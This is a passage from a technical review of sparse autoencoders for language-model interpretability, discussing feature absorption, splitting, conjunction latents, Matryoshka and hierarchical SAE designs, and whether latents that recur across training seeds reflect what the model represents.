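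They found the same arrangement in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-2b. One latent fired on most words that start with S, but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier learned for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short", so it added a similar amount of that direction.

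Chanin and colleagues tested whether this mattered to the model by asking it for the first letter of words and removing latents one at a time. For "short", removing the "short" latent hurt the answer far more than removing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction and repeated the test, so this latent affected spelling only through the general feature it had absorbed.

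For conjunctions, this means a part can be important inside a latent even when its cosine with that latent is far too low to count as a match under any matching rule. It also supports the concern that the effect of intervening on a whole latent may come entirely from its parts.

Chanin and colleagues also measured how often absorption happens. For each letter, they looked for words that the linear classifier recognised but the SAE's first-letter latents missed, and counted a case if one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. This leaves out cases where several latents absorb the feature together or where the general latent still fires weakly, so the true rate is probably higher. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested. It was more common in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and more common at low L0, where splitting also increased. In one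 SAE, the latent for words starting with L had split into one for capital letters and one for small letters. They consider this split harmless because both latents are easy to find.

SAEs can also lose a hierarchy without absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) checked whether an SAE's latents for two concepts were nested when one concept contained the other. The share of pairs whose latents were not nested rose from 12% to 63% as the narrower concept became smaller and L0 increased. But the broader latent missed most of the narrower concept in only 1.5% to 22% of pairs. Absorption, which gets worse at low L0, therefore explains little of this loss.

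A theoretical result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) connects splitting and absorption. It describes the best possible dictionary under an L1 penalty, ignoring the limits of a real encoder. Such a dictionary has no latent that fires only when another particular latent is active, so a "labrador" latent that always fired together with "dog" would be unstable. Splitting avoids this by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed. Absorption keeps the "dog" latent but restricts it to dogs that have no latent of their own, so it becomes one more category in the split.

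Dorrell tested this on a GPT-2 SAE and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used for training, but did find violations on French and German text and on code. Whether two latents are nested can therefore depend on the text used to compare them, as well as on the dictionary.

The theorem also applies to genuine conjunctions, where the model adds an interaction component to red squares on top of "red" and "square". A separate latent for that component would fire only when "red" does, and by the theorem an optimal dictionary has no such latent. With all three components at strength 1, separate latents have a total L1 of 3, while a single "red square" latent has an L1 of 1.73. An ordinary SAE should therefore fold the interaction component into a conjunction latent even if the model keeps it separate, so the absence of a separate latent is no evidence against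 a separate interaction component.

### Do small dictionaries build conjunctions from parts?

If large dictionaries replace parts with conjunctions, the latents for those parts should fire together in small dictionaries. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for latents that fire on the same tokens more often than chance, in GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents and in Gemma Scope. These latents formed clusters, which became smaller and less common as the dictionary grew. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE might fire "red" and "circle" latents together where a larger one has a single "red circle" latent.

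In some clusters, the latents do seem to combine, each representing part of the input. In the first layer of GPT-2, each day of the week had its own latent, and another latent fired when the day's name had no space before it. "Friday" without a space activated both the Friday latent and the no-space latent. On its own, the no-space latent looked like a second latent for Tuesday, and its role became clear only from the latents it fired with. In Gemma-2-2b, one latent fired on "of" in phrases about quantities, while others responded to "some of" and "all of". The relative strengths of those other latents followed the meaning, with "many of" closer to "some of" and "almost all of" closer to "all of". A comparable SAE with a lower L0 had a similar cluster, but with more sharply separated categories.

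The trend with width is weaker evidence than these examples. In the larger GPT-2 dictionaries, about 30 latents were active per token, which makes 435 active pairs. The number of possible pairs grows about 4,000 times between 768 and 49,152 latents, so an average pair must fire together much less often even if no latent becomes a conjunction. Clarke and colleagues compared the counts with those expected if latents fired independently. This helps, but splitting "red" into "crimson" and "scarlet" would also weaken its link with "circle", and they leave open why the clusters shrink. Testing the "red circle" explanation would require following particular clusters and checking whether a single latent replaces each one in a wider SAE.

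### Does splitting ever stop?

In Dorrell's theory, latents stop splitting only when every ray of data has its own latent. A ray is a straight line outwards from the decoder bias. If the strengths of colour and shape are in a fixed ratio, the coloured shapes lie on nine rays, so nine conjunction latents would be enough. If the strengths vary independently, every ratio of red to square is a separate ray, and the "red square" latent can keep splitting.

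Actual training may stop well before that. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that dozens of latents could divide up the circle before the loss levelled off. In a simulation where extra latents kept lowering the loss on one very common feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. But when the points' distance from the circle's centre also varied, the loss levelled off with fewer latents. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is closer to real language models.

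Results on trained networks also differ. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained SAEs on a small network whose tasks limited how many meaningful features it could have. With a moderate L1 penalty, the estimated number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a very weak penalty it kept rising. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The number of active latents grew roughly in line with dictionary size, from about 4,000 to 32,000. The paper attributes this growth to splitting rather than to new features.

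For comparison, the same paper split the model's weights into components, requiring that any combination of unimportant ones could be removed without changing the output. About 6,500 to 7,000 components were in use, however many the method allowed. We would hope to see a stable count like this from units that belong to the model. But the requirement was only partly met. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that a deliberate search still found combinations of unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically.

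An SAE with as many latents as there are features can still fail to learn those features. The survey describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 features and 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally frequent, two common SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only three features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. An SAE may therefore have a conjunction latent without latents for its parts because training failed, not because the model lacks the parts.

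### What the different views predict about width

A "red square" latent could be a genuine feature, a pure conjunction that lowers the sparsity penalty, or a blend that the dictionary learns because it has too few latents. These possibilities lead to different but overlapping expectations about what happens as the dictionary grows.

| | Genuine conjunction | Pure conjunction, from sparsity | Blend, from too few latents |
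|---|---|---|---|
| First appears | earlier, the larger its interaction component | later than an equally common feature | in small dictionaries |
| Part latents | survive, but silent on red squares | survive, but silent on red squares | missing or mixed |
| In wider dictionaries | persists, and may split | persists, and may split | separates into parts |

We can estimate the timing of the first appearance from the simplest model that Michaud and colleagues use, in which an SAE gives its latents to whatever lowers the loss most. They assume that the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If a combination has frequency $p$ and a latent for it saves a loss of $g$ each time it occurs, the dictionary size at which the latent first appears is then roughly

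$$N \propto (g\,p)^{-1/(1+\alpha)}$$

In the earlier numerical example, $g$ was about 0.90 for a missing feature and 0.056 for a pure "red square" latent. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the value in their simulation, the pure conjunction needs a dictionary about six times as wide as an equally common feature does. An interaction component half as long as either part raises $g$ to 0.30, and the conjunction then needs a dictionary only about twice as wide. If the component is as long as a part, the conjunction needs no wider a dictionary than the feature does. These numbers depend on the assumptions, but among equally common conjunctions, those with larger interaction components should still appear first.

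The comparison works only if we know how often the combination occurs. A very common pure conjunction can appear at a smaller width than a rare genuine one, so the width at which a latent first appears is weak evidence by itself of which kind it is.

The other two rows can identify blends but not genuine conjunctions. Blends should separate as the dictionary grows, so a conjunction latent that persists across a wide range of sizes is probably not a blend. It could still be genuine or a product of sparsity, since both kinds lower the loss at any larger width. The part latents don't distinguish these two kinds, because both produce the same pattern under Dorrell's result, in which "red" fires on red circles but not on red squares. If every red thing has its own conjunction latent, the "red" latent may disappear.

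The sparsity argument doesn't imply that every wide dictionary will be full of conjunctions. The wide SAEs that Bolik and colleagues trained on synthetic data mostly kept features separate, which is consistent with the argument because many conjunctions are rare. Two independent features that each occur on 1% of inputs occur together on only 0.01%, so a dictionary would need to be far wider to include a pure conjunction latent for them than to include the features themselves. Pairs that recur constantly in text, such as the words of a fixed phrase, are the most likely to get a latent in smaller dictionaries, and they are also the pairs for which it is most plausible that the model has learned something about the combination.

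## How do Matryoshka, hierarchical and other designs treat conjunctions?

Most of the SAEs discussed so far are trained only to reconstruct their inputs accurately with few active latents. Some newer designs add further requirements, often to stop an SAE from merging or splitting features. Designs also differ in how well their dictionaries agree between seeds. A design can improve this agreement while also strengthening the training incentive to learn conjunctions.

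### Which designs agree best between seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five designs on one layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. These are their results at an L0 of about 60, with the shares of latents that almost never (unstable) or almost always (stable) recur:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
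| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The designs that are more stable across seeds reconstruct activations less accurately, which Gerasimov and colleagues describe as a trade-off. They suspect that the hard limit on active latents causes most of the seed dependence, because TopK and BatchTopK give nearly identical results.

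Poor reconstruction can't fully explain the gap in unstable latents, because the gap remains between SAEs that reconstruct about equally well. A ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 explained 85.6% of the variance and had 0.6% unstable latents, while a TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 explained 86.2% and had 5.3%. A JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 and a TopK SAE with an L0 of 80 both explained 90.2%, but had 3.8% and 11.8% unstable latents, respectively. In both comparisons, the more stable SAE had more active latents.

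Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU and Gated SAEs, both trained with an L1 penalty, share more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with TopK and BatchTopK scoring highest and a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK among the designs that scored lower. Their ReLU SAEs had many latents that almost never fired and hardly matched between runs, which lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss to revive inactive latents, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies also used different models and chose their settings differently, so I wouldn't treat either ranking as general.

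HierarchicalTopK illustrates why a design's stability is weak evidence about how many conjunctions it learns. It trains one dictionary for several sparsity budgets at once, so the few strongest active latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, as must each larger set. Suppose a red square has activation $c + s$ and the smallest budget is one latent. A "red" latent leaves a squared error of 1, while a "red square" latent leaves none. HierarchicalTopK should therefore favour conjunctions more than plain TopK does, even though more of its latents recur. This is an inference from the loss, as Gerasimov and colleagues did not count conjunctions in any of the designs.

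### The Matryoshka loss

A Matryoshka SAE also has nested reconstructions, but it nests the dictionary and not the set of active latents. Bussmann and colleagues train it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\lVert x - \left(W^{\text{dec}}_{1:m}\, f_{1:m}(x) + b^{\text{dec}}\right) \right\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains the prefix sizes. For each size $m$, the SAE reconstructs the input from the first $m$ latents and the decoder bias, and the loss adds the squared error. The largest $m$ is the full dictionary size, so its term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The auxiliary loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, weighted by $\alpha$, provides a training signal for inactive latents.

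The encoder runs once per input and selects the active latents from the whole dictionary. Each prefix uses the active latents that fall inside it, so a latent in the first group affects every term, while a latent in the last group affects only one.

Suppose a Matryoshka SAE for coloured shapes has two prefixes. The first contains six latents for the colours and shapes, and the second adds nine more. If the model represents a red square as just the sum of its colour and shape vectors, the "red" and "square" latents reconstruct it perfectly in both prefixes, so a later "red square" latent can't reduce the error. If that latent fires in place of "red" and "square", no latent in the first prefix fires on red squares, and that prefix has an error of 2.

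Now let the model add an interaction component $r$ to red squares, at right angles to both parts and half as long as either. The possible errors on a red square are then:

| Latents that fire | Error of first 6 | Error of all 15 | Sum | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" and "square" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 |
| "red", "square" and a later latent for $r$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| "red square" alone | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 1 |

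An ordinary SAE is trained only on the error from all 15 together, so it should use "red square" alone. The Matryoshka loss favours keeping the parts and giving $r$ its own latent, if the lower error justifies an extra active latent.

This makes genuine conjunctions look different in the two designs. The ordinary latent points along $c + s + r$, and the Matryoshka latent points along $r$ alone. If $r$ has length $\rho$ and the parts have length 1, the cosine between the two decoder directions is

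$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2 + \rho^2}}$$

For $\rho = 0.5$ this is 0.33. It reaches the usual threshold of 0.7 only when $r$ is about 1.4 times as long as either part. So both SAEs could represent the same interaction, but the conjunction would be counted as not recurring if we compared their decoder directions.

### When a conjunction still pays

The Matryoshka loss weakens the incentive to merge features but does not remove it. Under a TopK limit, a conjunction latent frees a slot for another latent, and this may still lower the total loss by more than the error it causes in the early prefixes raises it.

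Suppose there are $n$ equally weighted prefixes, the part latents are in the first group, and the conjunction latent is in group $g$. Replacing the parts with the conjunction adds an error of 2 to each of the $g - 1$ terms that don't include the conjunction latent. If a latent in the first group fills the free place and removes a squared error of $q$, it does so in all $n$ terms. The replacement pays if

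$$q > \frac{2(g-1)}{n}$$

With five prefixes, $q$ must exceed 0.4 for a conjunction in the second group and 1.6 for one in the last. Since TopK leaves out the weakest latents, $q$ will often be well below 1, so pure conjunctions should be rare in late groups. In the first group the threshold is zero, as in an ordinary TopK SAE, so a sufficiently common pair of features can still get a conjunction latent there. Finding a conjunction in the last group of a Matryoshka SAE is therefore more informative than finding one in the first.

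### What Matryoshka training changed

Bussmann and colleagues first tried the design on synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a feature could occur only if its parent did. An ordinary SAE with 20 latents showed absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE of the same size kept the parent latents active and recovered the feature directions almost exactly. Every feature in the tree had one parent, so the data contained nothing like "red square", which belongs under both "red" and "square".

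A similar effect appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because "Lily" now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that still fired on "Lily".

Their main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and a dictionary of 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. At an L0 of 40, compared with BatchTopK:

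| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The first two rows come from tests on words' first letters. Absorption silences general latents just as a conjunction latent silences its parts, so the drop from 0.49 to 0.05 suggests that part latents may also be silenced less often. It doesn't measure how many conjunction latents the dictionary contains. The small loss in reconstruction is expected if the SAE can no longer reduce its number of active latents by silencing general ones. Training also took about 50% longer.

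To measure composition, Bussmann and colleagues found each latent's most similar neighbour in the same dictionary and averaged the cosines between their decoder directions. Matryoshka SAEs had a considerably lower average than the other designs, which the authors take as a sign of less composition. For an additive model of coloured shapes, however, this average depends on more than the number of conjunctions:

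| Latents in the dictionary | Average highest cosine |
|---|---|
| Six parts | 0 |
| Nine conjunctions | 0.50 |
| Six parts and nine conjunctions | 0.71 |
| Only "red square", "blue circle" and "green triangle" | 0 |

A dictionary made only of conjunctions can score as well as one made only of parts if no two of its conjunctions share a part. Latents for "crimson" and "scarlet" would raise the average, although neither is a conjunction. Absorption also raises it, as with "ruby" and "red". Matryoshka training greatly reduces absorption, so the average should fall even if the number of conjunctions stays the same.

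In the appendix, Bussmann and colleagues also trained meta-SAEs on dictionaries of up to 36,864 latents, again with about four active meta-latents per direction. At the largest size, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the BatchTopK directions and 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka directions. The gap widened as the dictionaries grew. This supports the claim that Matryoshka latents share less with each other, but 42% is still high. If the 9,216 meta-latents had random directions, I estimate that the best four would explain only about 2% in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Either many Matryoshka latents are still compositions or the model's own features overlap, and we can't tell which from the meta-SAE.

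### Blends in the early prefixes

Chanin and colleagues object that the first levels of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs, so they blend correlated features. They argue that Matryoshka SAEs solve absorption but increase this blending, which is called hedging.

Coloured shapes show how such a blend could produce new conjunctions. Suppose the first prefix has room for only three colour latents, and that 60% of red things are squares, 20% are circles and 20% are triangles. Ignoring the bias and the later prefixes, the best decoder direction for "red" is

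$$c_{\text{red}} + 0.6\,s_{\text{square}} + 0.2\,s_{\text{circle}} + 0.2\,s_{\text{triangle}}$$

This lowers the average error of the first prefix on red things from 1 to 0.56. But on a red circle, the later latents must then add $0.8\,s_{\text{circle}} - 0.6\,s_{\text{square}} - 0.2\,s_{\text{triangle}}$. If the mix of shapes is different among blue things, a blue circle needs a different correction. A plain "circle" latent can't make the right correction for every colour, but if each coloured shape has its own later latent, a single active latent can make the correction.

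The SAE would then have a late "red circle" latent even though the model only adds colour to shape. Its firing pattern and its position in the last group would suggest a genuine conjunction. But its decoder direction would lie entirely within the span of the shape directions, whereas an interaction component would lie at least partly outside that span.

As a remedy, Chanin and colleagues propose a *balance Matryoshka SAE*, which multiplies each prefix's error by its own coefficient. Setting every coefficient except the last to zero gives an ordinary SAE, so intermediate values trade absorption against hedging. They tested this on Gemma-2-2b and on synthetic data in which three child features occur only with one parent. Bussmann and colleagues had earlier weighted each prefix by the number of latents it added. After training on 200 million tokens, this brought the language model's loss close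 to the BatchTopK result but made absorption worse. The number and kind of merged latents should therefore vary between Matryoshka SAEs with different weightings.

### Do Matryoshka latents recur more often?

The direct evidence is mixed on whether giving latents a preferred order makes runs agree more. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, trained ten runs of each design on synthetic data with 100 features, five of them active on each input. The average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.572 for ordinary TopK SAEs, 0.538 for Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes and 0.531 for those with random prefixes. The data had common and rare features but no hierarchy of parent and child features for Matryoshka training to use.

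Wang and colleagues propose an *Ordered SAE*, which uses prefixes of every possible length. On the same data, its runs matched each other more closely (0.664) and came much closer to the true features (0.814, against about 0.5 for the others). But on synthetic data modelled on the experiments of Song and colleagues, it was only about as consistent as other designs. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents, its earliest latents were more consistent between seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but its dictionary as a whole was less consistent. Its advantage over random prefixes disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents.

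They also prove that an Ordered SAE recovers the true features in order of frequency, under a condition on the spark of the dictionary. The proof relies on a lemma that any dictionary that minimizes the sum of prefix errors also minimizes the full error. The lemma may not hold when features are correlated, because hedging blends them, which lowers the early prefix errors but raises the full error.

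### Dictionaries with built-in parents

A Matryoshka SAE puts general latents before specific ones, but unlike two other designs, it doesn't record which specific latent belongs to which general one.

The *hierarchical SAE* comes from Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. It builds on evidence that language models represent "corgi" as a direction for "dog" plus a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Each top-level latent has its own small SAE, which runs only when that latent fires:

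$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } k} \left( z_j\, d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \text{SAE}_j\!\left(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x\right) \right)$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of top-level latent $j$ and $d_j$ is its decoder direction. The matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ reduces the input to four or eight numbers, the small SAE activates one of its 16 or 64 *sublatents*, and $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$ maps the result back. The loss also includes one tenth of the reconstruction error from the top-level latents alone, so that they remain meaningful without their sublatents.

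Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activations from Gemma 2-2B on multilingual Wikipedia text. It had better reconstruction and less absorption than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. They also compared the eight strongest latents at the end of a sentence with those at the end of its translation. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 latents differed, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE. One top-level latent stood for marriage, with sublatents for divorce and engagement. Another stood for airports, and one of its sublatents stood for US airports.

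*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) allows more than two levels. Every latent has one parent in an earlier layer of the tree, or none if it is attached directly to the root. A latent can fire only if its parent does. The loss sums the errors after each layer, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the algorithm moves inactive latents to parents that have more error left to explain.

Cao and colleagues argue that a latent can be active whenever another is without being its parent. In one Tree SAE, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. They therefore add a *reconstruction condition*, which requires the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with the direction that a linear classifier finds best identifies the child's inputs. The time latent failed this test as a parent of the political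 latent but passed it as a parent of two latents for narrower kinds of time.

They then compared designs on GPT-2 with 24,576 latents, counting a pair as valid only if both decoder directions were among the five closest to the classifier's direction. Tree SAEs had the largest share of valid pairs. Their decoder similarity was slightly worse than that of Matryoshka SAEs, but both did much better than TopK. The main drawback was that many latents never fired.

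The comparison also included *matching pursuit SAEs*, which choose latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over. These had the best reconstruction, but they had more absorption than TopK and latents that were more similar to each other. This is consistent with the arithmetic for coloured shapes. If "red square", "red" and "square" latents were all available, the first step on a red square would choose "red square", because its inner product with the input is 1.41 and the others' are 1.

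### Can a latent have two parents?

A red square is both a red thing and a square thing, but a hierarchical SAE or a Tree SAE can store a "red square" latent under only one of the two. It can still learn the conjunction, because a latent under "red" can use its own encoder to detect squares and its decoder direction to represent the interaction component. But the hierarchy doesn't record the link to "square". One run could put the latent under "red" and another under "square", so two dictionaries might contain the same conjunction in different places.

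Both designs can also produce latents that fire like conjunctions but have the decoder direction of only one part. Suppose there is no general "square" latent, and "red", "blue" and "green" each have a child for squares. The child of "red" fires only on red squares. But if the model adds colour to shape, the best decoder direction for this child is $s_{\text{square}}$, the same as for the other two children. Someone who labels it from the inputs it fires on will call it "red square", while a comparison of decoder directions will match it to "square".

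The hierarchical SAE even encourages this, because sublatents don't count towards the limit of $k$. If "square" is a sublatent of "red", a red square uses one top-level place instead of two. Using the sublatent adds a loss of 0.1, compared with the error of 1 that "red" leaves on its own. The "US airport" sublatent could be an example, if the model adds "US" to "airport" as it would to any other noun. We could check this by comparing its decoder direction with those of similar sublatents under other parents, such as US states or US companies. If the directions agree, there is no sign of an interaction.

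Allowing only one active sublatent per parent creates further conjunctions. If size and shape are both stored under "red", the SAE must either represent a large red square with a single "large square" sublatent or leave out one of the two properties. A top-level latent for either property would avoid the problem.

Matryoshka SAEs have no such restriction, because they don't assign parents. Bussmann and colleagues inferred parents afterwards, from how closely one latent's activations followed another's on the inputs where the second was active. Some latents had more than one parent by this measure, but the published trees keep only the strongest link for readability. The omitted links would be a good place to look for conjunctions, though the example of the political latent shows that some would be spurious.

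### Which Matryoshka latents survive retraining

In their work on distillation, Martin-Linares and Ling looked for a small set of Matryoshka latents that stay useful when the SAE is retrained. They began with a public Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2B and scored each latent in its first prefix by multiplying the latent's activation by the effect that a small change along its decoder direction would have on the model's next-word loss. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total score, called it the *core*, and trained a new SAE around it. They ran seven such cycles, and 197 latents were in the core in both of the last two cycles.

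These 197 latents did not recur independently. Each new SAE was initialized with frozen copies of the core's encoder vectors, while the biases, the decoder and all other latents were trained from scratch. The experiment therefore tests whether a supplied encoder direction remains useful, not whether a new run would find it.

As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling gave another SAE a core of 197 random directions. That SAE gradually stopped using them, whereas the SAE with the distilled core kept using its core. This shows that the distilled directions are better than random ones. A harder test would have compared them with 197 ordinary latents from a trained SAE, many of which might also have stayed in use.

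The number of latents that carried over depended strongly on sparsity. In shorter runs of four cycles, few carried over at *k* between 20 and 80, many did at 160 and 320, and training broke down at 640. The main experiment used *k* = 320, so its core may not be typical of the sparser SAEs that people usually interpret.

The selection also provides little evidence about conjunctions. Candidates could come only from the core and the first prefix, which excludes the later groups, where a separate latent for an interaction component would be most likely to appear. A "red square" latent in the first prefix could score highly just because the model uses red and square separately. Since the encoder's bias changed from one cycle to the next, even a latent that survived could have fired on "red and square" in one SAE and on "red or square" in the next.

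## Does recurrence show that the model represents the conjunction?

Suppose that ten SAEs with different seeds all have a "red square" latent. The argument that the model therefore represents red squares as a unit goes like this:

1. The ten latents really are the same latent.
2. The SAEs started from different weights, so they don't agree merely because they began alike.
3. Something that all ten runs share must have produced the latent.
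4. The runs share the model, so the latent reflects something that the model represents.

Researchers who recommend measuring consistency usually claim less than this. Song and colleagues argue that a latent found in many runs is probably not an accident of a single run, but they attribute it to patterns in the data, not to the model. Brzozowski and Chung describe a stronger view, that a latent that reappears across seeds probably corresponds to real computational structure, but they accept recurrence as evidence for this only if the runs converged from different starting points.

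Matching decoder directions don't even show that two latents have similar effects on the model's output. Li made copies of trained SAEs that kept every decoder direction but moved the encoder vectors and biases to other latents. Each latent then had a perfect match by decoder cosine, but across 640 pairs, removing the match never had nearly the same effect on the output as removing the original.

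The best general support for the argument comes from *Beyond SAEs*, which found that, on synthetic data, methods whose runs agreed more also recovered the true features better. But each data point is one method's average in one setting, so the correlation shows that consistent methods tend to be accurate. It doesn't show whether a dictionary's recurring latents match the true features better than its other latents do.

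The last step is the weakest because the runs share the text, loss, sparsity level and dictionary size as well as the model. A latent could come from the combination of these.

### An artifact that every run learns

In the model that only adds colour to shape, always at the same strengths, for example, the activations lie on nine lines, one for each coloured shape. An SAE with nine latents, one active at a time and no decoder bias, needs one latent per line to reconstruct the activations without error. Every run that finds the best solution therefore learns the same nine conjunctions.

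The latents match perfectly across independent runs because of something the runs share, yet the model has no interaction component for any of the nine conjunctions. Changing the settings would reveal the mistake of inferring such components from the match. More seeds would not reveal it, and longer training would only bring the runs closer together. With six latents, two of them active at a time, a dictionary of parts reconstructs the same activations perfectly, but a dictionary of six conjunctions cannot.

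In real SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues observe that splitting, absorption and composition get worse as dictionaries grow. They similarly attribute this to the training objective rather than to a failure to optimise it. If they are right, training with a new seed would not fix these problems, because the seed changes where optimisation starts but not the objective. The toy SAE of Chanin and colleagues fits this account, since it merged two features only when one never occurred without the other.

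Real activations are less regular than the nine sums. Colour and shape may vary in strength or occur separately, and either of these weakens the incentive to merge them. So we usually don't know whether the objective favours an artifact for a given conjunction in a language model.

### The giraffe objection

Suppose a model draws whatever animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers compute fifty numbers that describe the animal, such as its furriness, size and tail length. The later layers draw the picture from these numbers alone.

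An SAE trained on the later layers might well learn one latent for giraffes and one for elephants. A larger SAE might add one for fat giraffes. These latents would probably recur across seeds, because users often ask for giraffes and the fifty numbers are similar each time. But the later layers don't use "giraffe" as a unit. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the model would draw one, even if it had never done so in training. The giraffe latent accurately describes the data passing through those layers, but not what the layers compute.

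"Giraffe" is in effect a conjunction of settings. To represent the settings separately, an SAE would have to keep about fifty latents active on every drawing, which its sparsity penalty discourages.

One reply is that language models, unlike the drawing model, perform a vast number of tasks, only a few of which matter for any one input. The SAE's dictionary has to cover all of them, so it may not have room for a thousand separate animal latents if fifty shared ones can represent the same animals. This is a good reason to expect that SAEs don't merge everything. But it applies less to very common combinations, which are the first to get their own latents, and it gets weaker as dictionaries grow.

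### What ten recurrences are worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the shared objective matters. Suppose that a genuine conjunction recurs in 95% of new runs. An artifact has a 0.6 probability of being favoured by the objective, in which case it also recurs in 95% of runs. Otherwise it is an accident of one run and recurs in only 10%. Now suppose we find a conjunction latent in one SAE, train ten more SAEs with new seeds, and find the latent in all ten.

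To update the odds that the latent is genuine, we multiply them by the probability of this result for a genuine conjunction divided by its probability for an artifact. On average, an artifact recurs in $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.61$ of runs. Treating the ten runs as independent gives

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.61}\right)^{10} \approx 84$$

But the runs are not independent in this sense. If the objective favours the artifact in one run, it favours it in all of them. The correct factor is

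$$\frac{0.95^{10}}{0.6 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.4 \times 0.10^{10}} \approx \frac{1}{0.6} \approx 1.7$$

If we began with even odds, the wrong calculation makes us 99% confident that the conjunction is genuine, and the right one makes us 63% confident. Almost all of the legitimate gain comes from the first two runs:

| Recurrences | Factor if runs were independent | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
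| 2 of 2 | 2.4 | 1.65 |
| 3 of 3 | 3.8 | 1.67 |
| 10 of 10 | 84 | 1.67 |

Adding seeds can't raise the factor above one divided by the probability that the objective favours the artifact. The limit would be 5 if that probability were 0.2, and about 1.1 if it were 0.9. Nobody has measured this probability for real conjunction latents.

In Li's results, some latents are much more likely to recur than others. Li trained SAEs with five seeds in each of three settings and sampled 640 latents per setting. A match between latents from two seeds succeeded if removing either one changed the model's output in a similar way. In the setting with the fewest successes, 12% of pairs succeeded. If every latent had an independent 12% chance of succeeding with each of the other four seeds, we would expect practically none of the 640 to succeed with all four, but 50 did. In the other two settings, we would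 expect about 19 and 153 to do so, but 211 and 368 did. We would expect this variation whether the SAEs were finding genuine features or artifacts that the objective favours.

### What stability does rule out

Recurrence is still better evidence than a convincing label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in a text had activated the latent.

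In many settings, explanations for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones, especially for large models. In another control, which gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, scores were close to chance. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network may preserve or even amplify. But they also found that latents from random models mostly fired on one or a few words, in deep layers as well as early ones, while latents from trained models became less tied to particular words in deeper layers.

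Stability provides evidence of learning that a high explanation score alone doesn't. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a random GPT-2 as a control, explanations of its latents could still score highly, but the share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of matching thresholds. The text, architecture and SAE settings were the same as for the trained model, so they can't by themselves account for the large stable share in trained GPT-2, and something the model learned must contribute.

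The model could have learned only the parts of a conjunction. A "red square" artifact requires general directions for red things and square things, which a network with random weights has not learned. The artifact would therefore be stable in the trained model and missing from the random one, just like a genuine conjunction. The control doesn't answer the giraffe objection either, because the drawing model also had to learn its fifty numbers.

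### Agreement from a shared start

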